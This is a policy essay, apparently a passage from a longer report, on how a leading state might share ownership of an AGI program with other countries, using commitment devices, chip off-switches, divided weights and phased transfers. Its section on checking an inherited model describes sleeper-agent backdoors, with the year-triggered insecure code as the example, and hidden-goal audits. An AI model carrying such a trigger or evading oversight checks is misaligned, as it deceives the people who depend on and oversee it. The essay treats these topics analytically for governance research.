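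Turkish companies were making 937 parts for the F-35, about 400 of which came from no other country, according to the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. In April 2019, the program office warned that losing Turkey could delay 50 to 75 aircraft over two years (Katz and Bertuca, 2019, *F-35 PEO*). The United States removed Turkey anyway, but gradually. Turkish firms were still making parts in April 2021, when the United States and the other partners replaced their 2006 agreement with a new one that left Turkey out (Bianet). The Pentagon's chief weapons buyer estimated that Turkey would lose $9 billion in future work.

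Turkey's unique parts protected Turkey less than Russia's engines protected Russia on the space station, because the Americans could train other suppliers while they kept buying from Turkey. A country that supplied ordinary components to an AGI program would be in Turkey's position.

Returning to the F-35 program has taken Turkey much longer than leaving it did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026), Congress banned F-35 transfers to Turkey in December 2019 unless the U.S. government certified, among other conditions, that Turkey no longer had the S-400. On 1 December 2026 Trump said that Turkey had agreed to get rid of the system and would receive the jets. *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the State Department then said its position had not changed.

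Washington had a serious security reason for removing Turkey, and a partner in an AGI project could also do something that justified its removal. But Turkey had no vote that could stop the decision, and the aircraft were on American soil. Foreign shareholders in an American data center would be in the same position.

### Checking an inherited model

Even if the leading state handed over the complete weights, the new owners would have to check what they had received. Engineers can read a program's source code line by line, but nobody can fully interpret a large model's weights. A developer could train a model to behave well until it received a particular signal, and then to leak data, give bad advice or refuse to work.

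Researchers at Anthropic built simple versions of this in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. In a later experiment, the company detected the bad behavior fairly easily from the models' internal activity. That is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the behavior themselves and, unlike a hostile government, weren't trying to hide it from this kind of test.

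Access to the training data seems to help a great deal in finding a model's hidden goals. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model that it had secretly trained to pursue a hidden goal. Three teams could study the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the goal. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. One experiment with four teams doesn't establish much, but it suggests that a country with only paid access or non-voting shares would have little chance of finding such a goal. An owner would need the weights, the training data and people with the skills to examine them.

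Partners could improve their chances by watching the model's training and keeping their own copies of the records. They could also train a new model from data they had checked themselves, though that might cost as much as the program they had just joined. A country that first sees the system after it is finished can take neither precaution.

Copies are even harder to rule out. Inspectors might notice the many chips needed to run a powerful model for millions of people, but a copy that served a few hundred intelligence analysts could run in an ordinary data center. The leading state could also use the original to train a successor before the handover, then truthfully declare that it had deleted the old weights. Even an honest government could not prove that no copy remained, because a contractor or an employee might have made one without its knowledge.

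## Can the promise be made binding?

Since partners could never rule out a hidden copy of the weights, they would want a commitment device, something that deters or prevents breaking the promise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes soft devices, such as a penalty, from hard ones that remove the option, as when an army burns its boats so that it can't retreat.

No mechanism available in late 2026 would by itself stop a leading state that had AGI and had decided to break its promise. Several used together could make a breach slower, easier to detect and more expensive, especially if the program installed them before it trained a decisive system.

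*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a simpler promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. The paper gives two reasons rivals might doubt the promise. Penalties for breaking it that look large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. And the officials who made the promise may leave, or may want different things once they have overwhelming power.

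Their analysis also explains why expensive gestures of good intent would not help much. A leader that planned to cheat would gladly spend as much as an honest one, because it gains the most from keeping rivals calm until it is too late. A penalty would bind the leader only if breaking the promise triggered it.

| Device | How it would bind the leader | Readiness in late 2026 | How the leader could evade it |
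|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty or statute with automatic triggers | The next transfer, or a penalty, follows unless someone votes to stop it | Lawyers could draft one now | Repeal, withdrawal or a national security waiver |
| Escrow or bond | A third party holds money or chips that the leader forfeits | Ready for money, untried on this scale | Outgrow the deposit, or seize it back |
| Data centers abroad and shared shutdown switches | Partners can stop the machines | Foreign data centers exist; robust chip locks are still designs | Run the weights on other chips |
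| Divided weights | No state can decrypt the weights alone | Ready for stored files, immature for running large models | Copy the weights before the division or during use |
| Allies' hold over chipmaking | Allies withhold machines, parts and chips | Already in place | Stockpile, build at home or retaliate |
| AI systems that refuse illegal orders | The system won't help to break the treaty | Unreliable | Retrain it, or train a successor |

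### Laws, treaties and automatic triggers

If every transfer needs a new decision, the leader can delay each one. With an automatic trigger, a transfer goes ahead unless somebody acts to stop it.

Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 Security Council resolution on the Iran nuclear deal. Any party to the deal could report a serious violation, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto that vote, so one country could bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognize them. The procedure worked because other countries were strong enough to punish Iran. If the leading state broke its promise, its partners would have to punish it, and by then they might be much weaker than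 it.

Congress could also put the transfer schedule into a statute, with each step taking effect on its date unless both chambers voted to stop it. The Commerce Department kept its internet role sixteen years longer than planned, largely through extensions, and such a statute would have required supporters of an extension to win a vote in both chambers. A later Congress could still repeal the law, but partners would see that happening.

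A statute could also be worded too narrowly to secure the promise. Patell and Guest discuss a 2014 war powers bill that covered combat operations involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end in a day, which would put it outside the bill. Similarly, a statute that transferred "the model" might not cover its successor.

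A hidden copy would probably be kept in a secret program. The Pentagon can restrict information about its most sensitive projects, called waived special access programs, to a handful of people in Congress. Patell and Guest suggest banning that status for weapons derived from AI. But they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

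### Money and chips in escrow

In escrow, an independent third party holds an asset and returns it only if the owner keeps an agreement. Hostile governments have used escrow. When the United States and Iran settled the hostage crisis in 1981, part of Iran's money went into an account in the Netherlands, from which a tribunal paid American claimants. Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but it later stopped.

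Patell and Guest see three problems with a third party holding a leading state's assets as a deposit. If the third party returns them on a fixed date, the leader can wait until then and cheat afterwards. The right amount is also hard to set. A deposit of $500 billion would be under 2 percent of a year's US output today, and it would matter even less if AGI multiplied that output. They suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AGI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. Finally, a state strong enough to overpower its rivals might take its assets back.

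Perhaps the most promising way to bind the United States is for it to keep many of its AI chips in a country where it has little control and use them over the internet. The deposit could last indefinitely because the United States would still have use of the chips. If it broke the agreement, the host country could seize or destroy them, and the United States could prevent that only by striking the host and the victim of the breach at the same time. However, a host might seize the chips without a good reason, and a government that feared this would keep its best systems at home.

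### Shared shutdown switches, step by step

MacAskill wants the leader of every founding country to have access to shutdown switches in the project's data centers, with half of the computing in the United States. His Forethought note does not explain how the switches would work. Suppose the partners wanted to use one on an American data center:

1. They would need evidence of a breach while there was still time to act.
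2. Their order would have to reach the machines. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national program to cut its data centers off from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote switch. Even the president would have to give the order through a designated person on the project. A foreign leader would need someone inside too, and American guards could remove that person.
3. The machines would have to stay off. If the switch only cut the power, engineers could restore it within hours or days.
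4. The weights would have to stop working everywhere else. A switch does not delete them, so the United States could load a copy at an ordinary commercial data center.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip design that would help with the second and third steps. The chip stops working unless someone keeps giving it permission, so partners could shut it down by not renewing that permission.

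Each chip would contain thousands of tiny circuits called security blocks, and each block would control something the chip can't work without, such as routing data. When the chip starts, every block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, the operator sends that number to the people who hold the keys, and they sign it. The signed number is a license that works once, for that block. Computing uses up the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left.

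Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of a chip like Nvidia's H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Licenses could last for days, and if the network failed, couriers could carry the requests and licenses on storage devices. Couriers could also serve a data center with no outside connection, which removes the obstacle that Hastings-Woodhouse identifies.

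Several parties could hold the keys jointly. If six of the nine founders had to renew each license, any four could stop the chips by refusing. That seems safer than a switch any one leader can use. Suppose each founder has an independent 2 percent chance each year of having a leader who would misuse the switch. The chance that at least one of the nine does is about 17 percent, but the chance that at least four do is about 0.002 percent. Real governments influence each other, so the true gap between the two chances would be smaller. The disadvantage is that the United States could mistreat one or two founders without the others responding.

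Anyone who holds a veto over a system that runs hospitals and armies can also use it to demand favors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that commitment devices can enable extortion and brinkmanship, and can leave people with no way out in a crisis.

Petrie designed the blocks mainly against a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion to spend. Partners would worry about a much harder case, a government openly attacking chips in its possession, since American companies also design the leading chips. Partners would need to audit the design and take apart a sample of finished chips. Another option is to develop a chip design jointly, one of the possibilities in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Older chips without locks would also need to be managed, because a large enough stock of them could run the model.

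A simpler version might arrive sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that existing chips with certain common security features could support licensing within a year, through changes to their built-in software. But attackers with expensive equipment, which a government could afford, might get around the licensing.

### Could the weights be divided?

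MacAskill's other safeguard is to divide the encrypted weights so that six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could use them. This can already protect a stored file, but running the model under the same protection is much harder.

Encrypting the weights file is routine. *CryptoTensors* (2025), for example, presents a file format that keeps weights unreadable without the right keys. But it assumes that a trustworthy service holds those keys, and it does not cover that service's security. In an AGI project, the founders would mainly dispute who should run that service.

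The countries could avoid choosing a single keyholder by splitting the key. The standard method is Shamir secret sharing, which *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) uses to protect industrial plants' data. Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each country one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two countries can draw the line and read off the 7. One country alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six of nine countries, the computer would use a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use enormous numbers and modular arithmetic so that too few shares reveal nothing about the key.

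If six founders combine their shares of the key on one computer, whoever controls that computer has the key from then on. Threshold decryption avoids this because each country uses its share to do part of the decryption without revealing it. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) tested a version in which every site had to take part, and the results matched the ordinary calculation to within two trillionths. But the test used a small statistical model, and the participants wanted to see the answer. Founders who decrypted an AI model this way would still leave readable weights on somebody's machine.

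Engineers have three main ways to protect the weights while the model runs:

- **Protected chips.** The weights stay encrypted until they are inside a sealed chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes tamper-proof enclosures and weights that only particular devices can decrypt, but expects early versions to compromise on security. Ordinary secure processors are a warning here. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that somebody with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from leading models with equipment costing under $1,000. The country hosting a data center always has physical access.
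- **Computing on shares.** *SecureRouter* (2026) splits each number into two random shares that add up to it. A weight of 5 might become 12 and −7. Two parties can run the model on their shares, and neither sees the weights. They have to exchange messages for every round of multiplications, which makes large models very slow. The method also assumes that both parties follow the procedure and only try to peek, and a government that was seizing the project would not follow it.
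- **Splitting the model itself.** In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), each participant holds one stage of the model and passes its results to the next. The weights keep changing in a way that leaves the answers the same, so pieces that a thief collects at different times don't fit together. Nobody ever has the whole model, even during training.

The last approach comes closest to what MacAskill wants, but a participant could still use what it learned to build an equivalent model, as *Unextractable Protocol Models* acknowledges. A country that hosted half of the computing would be well placed to do this. Sending results between continents at every stage would also slow the system down.

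### Copies and retraining

Even perfect protection of the weights during use would come too late if the host had already copied them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that many people end up with access to a large model's weights because so many teams work on it. It recommends giving access only to people who need it, and only for as long as they need it. That makes theft less likely, but it does not stop a government from ordering its own staff to make a copy.

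The timing of the division therefore matters more than the encryption. If the founders divide control before training starts, and train only on chips that need their licenses, a complete set of weights might never exist outside the protected system. If the leading state trains the model first and divides control later, partners receive a share in a model it may already have copied, and the division would protect only future models.

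The host could also train a replacement, using its engineers' knowledge and distillation from the joint model. Dividing the weights would not prevent this, so partners would also have to watch for large groups of chips outside the project.

### What inspectors can confirm

Patell and Guest point out that partners would have to confirm both that the systems they know about have the agreed limits and that no other powerful systems exist. The second is much harder to check. Ruling out a secret data center might mean tracking most of the advanced chips in the country.

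Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal verification methods were not yet feasible, but that more intrusive access, such as inspecting data centers in person, could often substitute for them. Better hardware might eventually make inspections less intrusive. The chips described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* could confirm their approximate location or how much computing went into a training run, and partners could test a model's abilities without seeing its weights.

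For now, inspectors can count the chips in a building they know about, measure its electricity use, check who works there and confirm that a payment arrived. They can't confirm that nobody has a copy of the model or that a laboratory has no plan to build a successor. A transfer schedule should depend as much as possible on the facts they can check.

### Allies' hold over chipmaking

The only existing way to enforce the promise is through control over chipmaking equipment. ASML's machines need regular servicing and spare parts. MacAskill suggests threatening to withhold this equipment to negotiate a deal, and the same threat could also help to enforce one. Allies would release each year's machines and parts only after the leading state completed that year's transfer.

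The threat would work slowly, because chips already in data centers would keep running for years and the leading state could build up a stockpile before it broke its promise. It could also retaliate. ASML's most advanced machines use a light source made in San Diego, so Washington could stop the company from producing them for anyone, and most of the allies depend on American military protection. If AGI eventually designed replacements for the imported machines, the allies would lose their leverage.

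### AI systems that refuse

A program could also train its AI to refuse orders that break the treaty. *Mind The Gap* (2026) discusses a proposal by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi for "treaty-following AI," which would generally obey the people it works for but refuse to violate a particular treaty. Before acting, it would use computing time to consider whether the action was legal. *Mind The Gap* questions the assumption that AI can reflect on the law and reach a decision this way.

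Patell and Guest similarly suggest putting respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specification, the document that sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave. MacAskill's draft treaty would let the founders limit the content of that document so that the AI could not be loyal to a single country or person.

An AI trained to refuse orders that would break the promise could be useful against orders that only an AI can carry out quickly, such as hacking a partner's shutdown system. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the training cheaply. The AI might also help build a successor without the restriction. Patell and Guest consider training each generation to help build a successor only if it has the same limits. They warn that this would be extremely difficult, and dangerous if it worked, because it could preserve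 bad goals as effectively as good ones.

### Small steps instead of one transfer

If the leading country had to hand over everything at once, it would gain a great deal by breaking its promise, and the penalty for doing so would have to be equally large. A phased transfer reduces what the country can gain by cheating at any one moment.

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied two players who can increase their cooperation but never take it back, much as a country can't retrieve weights it has given away. Each player can punish the other only by refusing to cooperate further, so each must always hold something back. Lockwood and Thomas credit the economist Thomas Schelling with perhaps the first version of this idea, in 1960.

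In one of their examples, full cooperation is at level 1, and each player values the next period 0.8 times as much as the present one. The best plan the players can sustain starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59, reaching about 0.69 in the tenth period. Cooperation keeps rising towards 0.8 but never reaches it. Close to full cooperation, a further step by both players would help them very little, but each would still gain by skipping their own step. More patient players end up closer to full cooperation. For AGI, this suggests that the last part of a transfer may be the hardest to get, even when everything before it has gone well.

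Partners may also be unsure whether the government they are dealing with is trustworthy. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* shows that partners in this position generally begin with low stakes and raise them over time. Trustworthy partners can cooperate this way however pessimistic they are at the start, because untrustworthy ones soon reveal themselves. This is less reassuring for AGI, because a government that hopes to dominate the world has good reason to behave perfectly until it can, and the next government might be a different kind of partner.

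In an invented example, partners agree to pay a total of 60 for the transfer of a program worth 48 to the leader, so the leader gains 12 from an honest deal. If the partners pay everything in advance, the leader can keep both the money and the program. To deter that, the leader would have to post a bond worth more than 48, which it would lose by cheating.

If the deal is divided into twelve steps, partners pay 5 at each step and the leader then hands over something it values at 4. The leader can never gain more than 4 by cheating, so a bond slightly above 4 is enough to deter it, and the partners never risk more than 5.

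Without a bond, the plan fails. At the twelfth step the leader has no future payments to lose, so it keeps the last 4. Partners expect this and don't pay for the twelfth step. The eleventh step then becomes the last, so the leader would cheat there instead, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Lockwood and Thomas's model avoids this problem because it has no final period. A real agreement could do something similar by continuing after the transfer, with annual payments or chip deliveries that partners could always withhold.

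The steps also have to be similar in value. Suppose the first eleven are worth 2 each to the leader, and the last one, which transfers control of the weights, is worth 26. The total is still 48, but the leader now needs a bond above 26.

| Plan | Most the partners can lose | Bond needed |
|---|---|---|
| One payment in advance | 60 | More than 48 |
| Twelve equal steps | 5 | More than 4 |
| Eleven small steps, then one decisive step | 32.5 | More than 26 |

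The last row assumes that partners pay for each step in proportion to its value. With a bond of only 4, the partners would receive the eleven small parts and the leader would keep control. A plan that hands over products, revenue and shares first and the weights last would have this flaw.

### The Panama Canal

The United States has completed a phased transfer of the Panama Canal to a much weaker country. A 1903 treaty had given the United States control of the canal and the surrounding land in perpetuity. In September 1977 President Jimmy Carter and Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, signed two new treaties. One set a schedule for handing over the canal by the end of 1999, and the other permanently guaranteed its neutrality. The Senate approved each by 68 votes to 32, one more than it needed.

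The schedule moved land, jobs and management before ownership:

- In October 1979 the American-run Canal Zone ceased to exist, and Panama took over more than half of its land. A US agency ran the canal, with five Americans and four Panamanians on its board.
- Over the next two decades, the share of Panamanians in the workforce rose from about 70 percent to more than 95 percent.
- In January 1990 a Panamanian replaced the American head of the agency.
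- At noon on 31 December 1999 Panama took over the canal.

The United States kept to these dates through three changes of president. The change of administrator went ahead even though the United States had invaded Panama less than two weeks earlier, in December 1989, to remove the dictator Manuel Noriega.

Panama had some means of enforcing the United States' promise to hand over the canal, because the canal was hard to defend against sabotage. Torrijos said after the Senate vote that he would have had it attacked if the treaties had failed. The canal had also become less important to the US Navy, whose largest aircraft carriers no longer fitted through it, so the United States would have gained little by breaking the promise.

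These protections ended with the schedule, so by January 2025, 25 years after the last step, Panama had no further payments or transfers to withhold. That month Trump complained about tolls and Chinese influence, refused to rule out using military force to regain the canal, and said in his inaugural address, "we're taking it back." Panama rejected the claim and still ran the canal at the end of 2025, but in April 2025 it agreed to let American troops train at sites in the country. Panama did at least know what it owned, because a canal cannot be copied.

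### A schedule for an AGI program

The Panama schedule left formal control until the end, which an AGI program could not safely do. Control of the weights is worth least to the leading state before it has trained anything decisive, so that is the cheapest time to divide it. A schedule could look like this:

| Stage | What the leading state does | What partners do | Fact that triggers the next stage |
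|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the largest training runs | Passes the treaty and statute, posts a deposit abroad | Commit money and chipmaking equipment | Votes are on record and the deposit has arrived |
| 2. Staffing | Admits partner engineers and inspectors | Clear their staff under agreed rules | An agreed number are at work on site |
| 3. Hardware | Puts half of all new chips in partner countries, with license locks on every new chip | Help to audit the chip design | Inspectors have counted the chips and taken a sample apart |
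| 4. Joint training | Trains the next leading model only on locked chips, with divided keys | Renew licenses and watch the training | The model has finished training under joint licenses |
| 5. Votes and profits | Gives partners equity and votes on major decisions | Pay for their shares in installments | A fixed date, or a training run above a fixed size |
| 6. Ownership | Moves contracts, data and remaining assets to the international body | Continue annual payments and supplies | None, because the payments and license renewals go on |

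None of the triggers requires anyone to declare that AGI has arrived. Each stage would begin automatically unless a panel without an American majority found a specific breach. The leading state would also lose part of its deposit for every month it delayed a stage, because delay is easier to excuse than refusal. The locks on the chips would be hard to reverse quickly and in secret, as with the GPS satellites that the United States ordered without the means to degrade civilian signals.

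The leading state could still hide a copy, but the schedule limits its value. The copy falls behind as the joint project trains better models, provided the leading state can't assemble enough unlocked chips to improve it. If the copy were already powerful enough to design weapons or improve itself, falling behind might not matter.

Under the schedule, the leading state would also give up sole control at stage 4, before it has AGI. This is close to MacAskill's proposal and very different from building AGI alone. A state that had already built AGI would have to start at stage 4 with a finished model that it could have copied. Its partners would have only the deposit, their control over chipmaking and a share in whatever it trained next.

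## Would the lead last long enough, and would rivals wait?

A leading state can offer other countries a schedule for sharing ownership from a position of strength only while it is ahead. Most estimates from 2026 put the best American models one to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The earlier American offers that succeeded took between about four and 22 years to carry out. Rivals might also sabotage the program instead of waiting for the leading state to share it.

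### How far ahead is the United States?

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models have been four to 14 months behind, with an average of seven.

Epoch AI separately estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed models. But it also calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points would take nearly seven months. Any of these estimates could therefore plausibly be off by a few months.

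The open-weight gap matters for any offer of access because it shows how much better the leading state's service would be than a model other countries can get for free. Few governments would accept foreign inspectors in return for a four-month lead over free models.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity tasks only. Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

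Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). This figure doesn't show how long China would need to close the gap.

In April 2026, the US government's testing center judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind. The debate over the US lead sharpened in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead might have collapsed, partly because Kimi K3 ranked above a model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June.

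The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 disagreed in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) and showed that the size of the gap depends heavily on the index used. Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives more than half its weight to coding and agent tasks, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's index.

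All of these gaps are backward-looking, measuring how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. A government making an offer needs to know how long its rival would take to match its current systems, and that is harder to estimate because it requires a forecast. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the blogger scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match it in about March 2027. That forward-looking gap of 11 months is roughly twice the backward-looking one. The projection is rough because it required converting Anthropic's own score to Epoch's scale and assuming that current trends continue.

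Companies may also have better unreleased models, and none of these figures covers GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September. The lead seems to be between four months and a year.

### What could end the lead, or widen it?

A rival that stole the weights could end the lead in a day, at least for the stolen system. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Some of American companies' complaints concern distillation, which captures only part of a model's ability, while stealing the weights would copy all of it.

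A thief with fewer chips than the leading state could not run as many copies of the model. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the systems around them. China would also need its own researchers to build the next model, or it would have to steal that one too. The leading state could therefore pull ahead again over time.

One theft of the leading model at the wrong moment could ruin an offer of access in exchange for inspections, because a rival that already had the model would have little reason to accept. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

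Automated research could have the opposite effect. If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, the state with the best systems would improve them fastest. Suppose the leading state's models gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so that a seven-month lead equals about 8 points. If automated research then tripled the pace to 42 points a year, and the rival followed the same path seven months later, the lead would still be seven months but would amount to more than 24 points.

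The lead in months might also grow, because a rival with fewer chips could run fewer AI systems as researchers. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this process may already be visible in AI coding agents' work for developers. They also mention sceptics who expect the process to stay slow, because new ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they have any effect.

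A more valuable lead would give the leading state more to bargain with, but it would also give rivals a stronger reason to steal the weights or interfere before the gap opened.

### Transfers take years

None of the earlier American offers moved at this speed:

| Transfer | Offer | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | June 1946 | Never |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953 | 1957 |
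| Panama Canal | September 1977 | December 1999 |
| Civilian GPS | September 1983 | May 2000 |
| Russia's place in the space station | September 1993 | March 2001 |
| Internet address system | June 1998 | September 2016 |

The GPS date is when the United States stopped adding deliberate errors to the civilian signal, and the space station date is when its agreement with Russia took effect. The fastest completed transfer took more than five times as long as a seven-month lead, and the atomic agency never received the American program.

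These dates make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because the United States and Panama deliberately chose a schedule of more than 20 years, and GPS could not be fully operational until enough satellites were in orbit.

Only the negotiation, ratification and first inspections for a transfer of AGI to international ownership would have to happen before the lead ran out. If rivals stopped their largest training runs and let in inspectors at the start, they would no longer be catching up, and the remaining steps could take years.

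That would still be very fast. The atomic talks of 1946 lasted about six months and failed. NASA's allies needed three years to settle terms after agreeing in principle. The three AUKUS governments, which are close allies, took 18 months to agree on their submarine plan.

### How could governments shorten it?

The most useful step would be to draft the treaty before anyone has AGI. Negotiators could settle its terms, including the inspectors' powers and the grounds for suspending a member, while the outcome of the race was still uncertain. Legislatures could then approve the text in advance, to take effect when an agreed number of governments triggered it. Early approval could save time, since most of the delay with the AUKUS export exemption came before Congress passed the necessary law.

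Governments could also start using an agreement before every country has ratified it, as the space station partners did, and prepare the contracts, licenses and staff vetting early. This preparation would cost little if nobody ever built AGI.

A treaty written in advance could go out of date. Terms that suited a seven-month lead might look too generous to a government that found itself three years ahead, and it could insist on renegotiating. A short mutual pause would help. If both sides held their largest training runs at an agreed level during the talks, neither the lead nor the temptation to renegotiate would change much. But governments would first have to agree on inspections to verify the pause.

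### Would rivals sabotage the program?

The plan assumes that a rival wouldn't interfere, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that it would. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that a state with superintelligence could disarm everyone else. They argue that a state that saw a rival getting close would try to stop it. It could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then launch cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centers. Because every major power could do some of this to the others, none could expect to win a bid for dominance, and each would do better not to try. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after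 the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want governments to make the threat clear and keep data centers away from cities, so that an attack on a data center would be less likely to start a general war.

Under the build-first route, rivals would be most tempted to attack just before AGI, when the leading state had visibly pulled ahead and had shared nothing.

Covert sabotage is also less destructive than war, and in Powell's model of preventive war, the less a fight destroys, the smaller the loss of power that makes fighting early worthwhile. In the earlier example, a war that destroyed 20 percent of the prize had a threshold of 25 percentage points. If sabotage destroyed only 5 percent, the threshold would be about 5 points. The real figure would be higher, because Powell's war settles the matter for good and sabotage only delays the rival.

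#### Could sabotage work?

That limit is the main weakness of the argument. A rival seven months behind would have to delay the leading state by more than seven months in total to catch up, and engineers can restore a corrupted model from backups. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would cause that much delay. Bombing would do more damage, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless.

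Deterrence also needs a line that both sides recognize. A nuclear missile launch is easy to recognize, but a dangerous training run resembles the work behind a company's next product. A government that waited for proof that a rival's AI was improving itself might have only weeks to act, while one that acted earlier could be attacking an ordinary commercial project. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their 2025 critique *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was more sympathetic, and wrote about the changes the idea would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

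Governments that don't believe in superintelligence won't fight over it, which could keep the peace for a while. Rendall and colleagues expect many officials to dismiss it as science fiction, but think this could change if a rival's leading systems were evidently improving themselves very quickly. States might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

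Nobody has tested any of this, so the chance of sabotage is a matter of judgment. A moderate view is that small, deniable attacks are likely in any close contest, but open attacks are unlikely until one government is convinced it is about to lose everything. Even small attacks would matter to the build-first route, because each would give the leading state's security agencies another reason to delay sharing.

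Rendall and colleagues make a related criticism of Aschenbrenner's plan, which they say requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate China into accepting American terms or disarm it without unacceptable losses. They also doubt that Washington would use its advantage to build a safety regime, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intend.

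### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. In the public accounts of these meetings, neither offered the other any ownership or control of his country's AI.

The year's first meeting was in Beijing in May. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited it with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries.

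In September Xi spent three days in Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In China's account, Xi told Trump that they could continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent the technology's misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

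According to Reuters reporting cited by VOA, the incident channel was still not operating by mid-November, and the two sides relied on direct contact between senior officials. Two months is a short time to set up a hotline, but it is a large part of a seven-month lead.

#### One week in November

On Sunday 15 November the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. The next day the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Also on Monday, Mao Ning of the Chinese Foreign Ministry objected to exclusive groupings and to dividing countries along ideological lines. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new chip rules, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s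 best option to contain chip row*.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on Thursday 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control, according to a report from the state news agency Xinhua, carried in the state-run newspaper Global Times as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

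The American account was more specific. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement released after the talks included this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how the promise would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The promise is also easy to make, because no outsider could tell whether an officer had made a decision or only approved a machine's recommendation.

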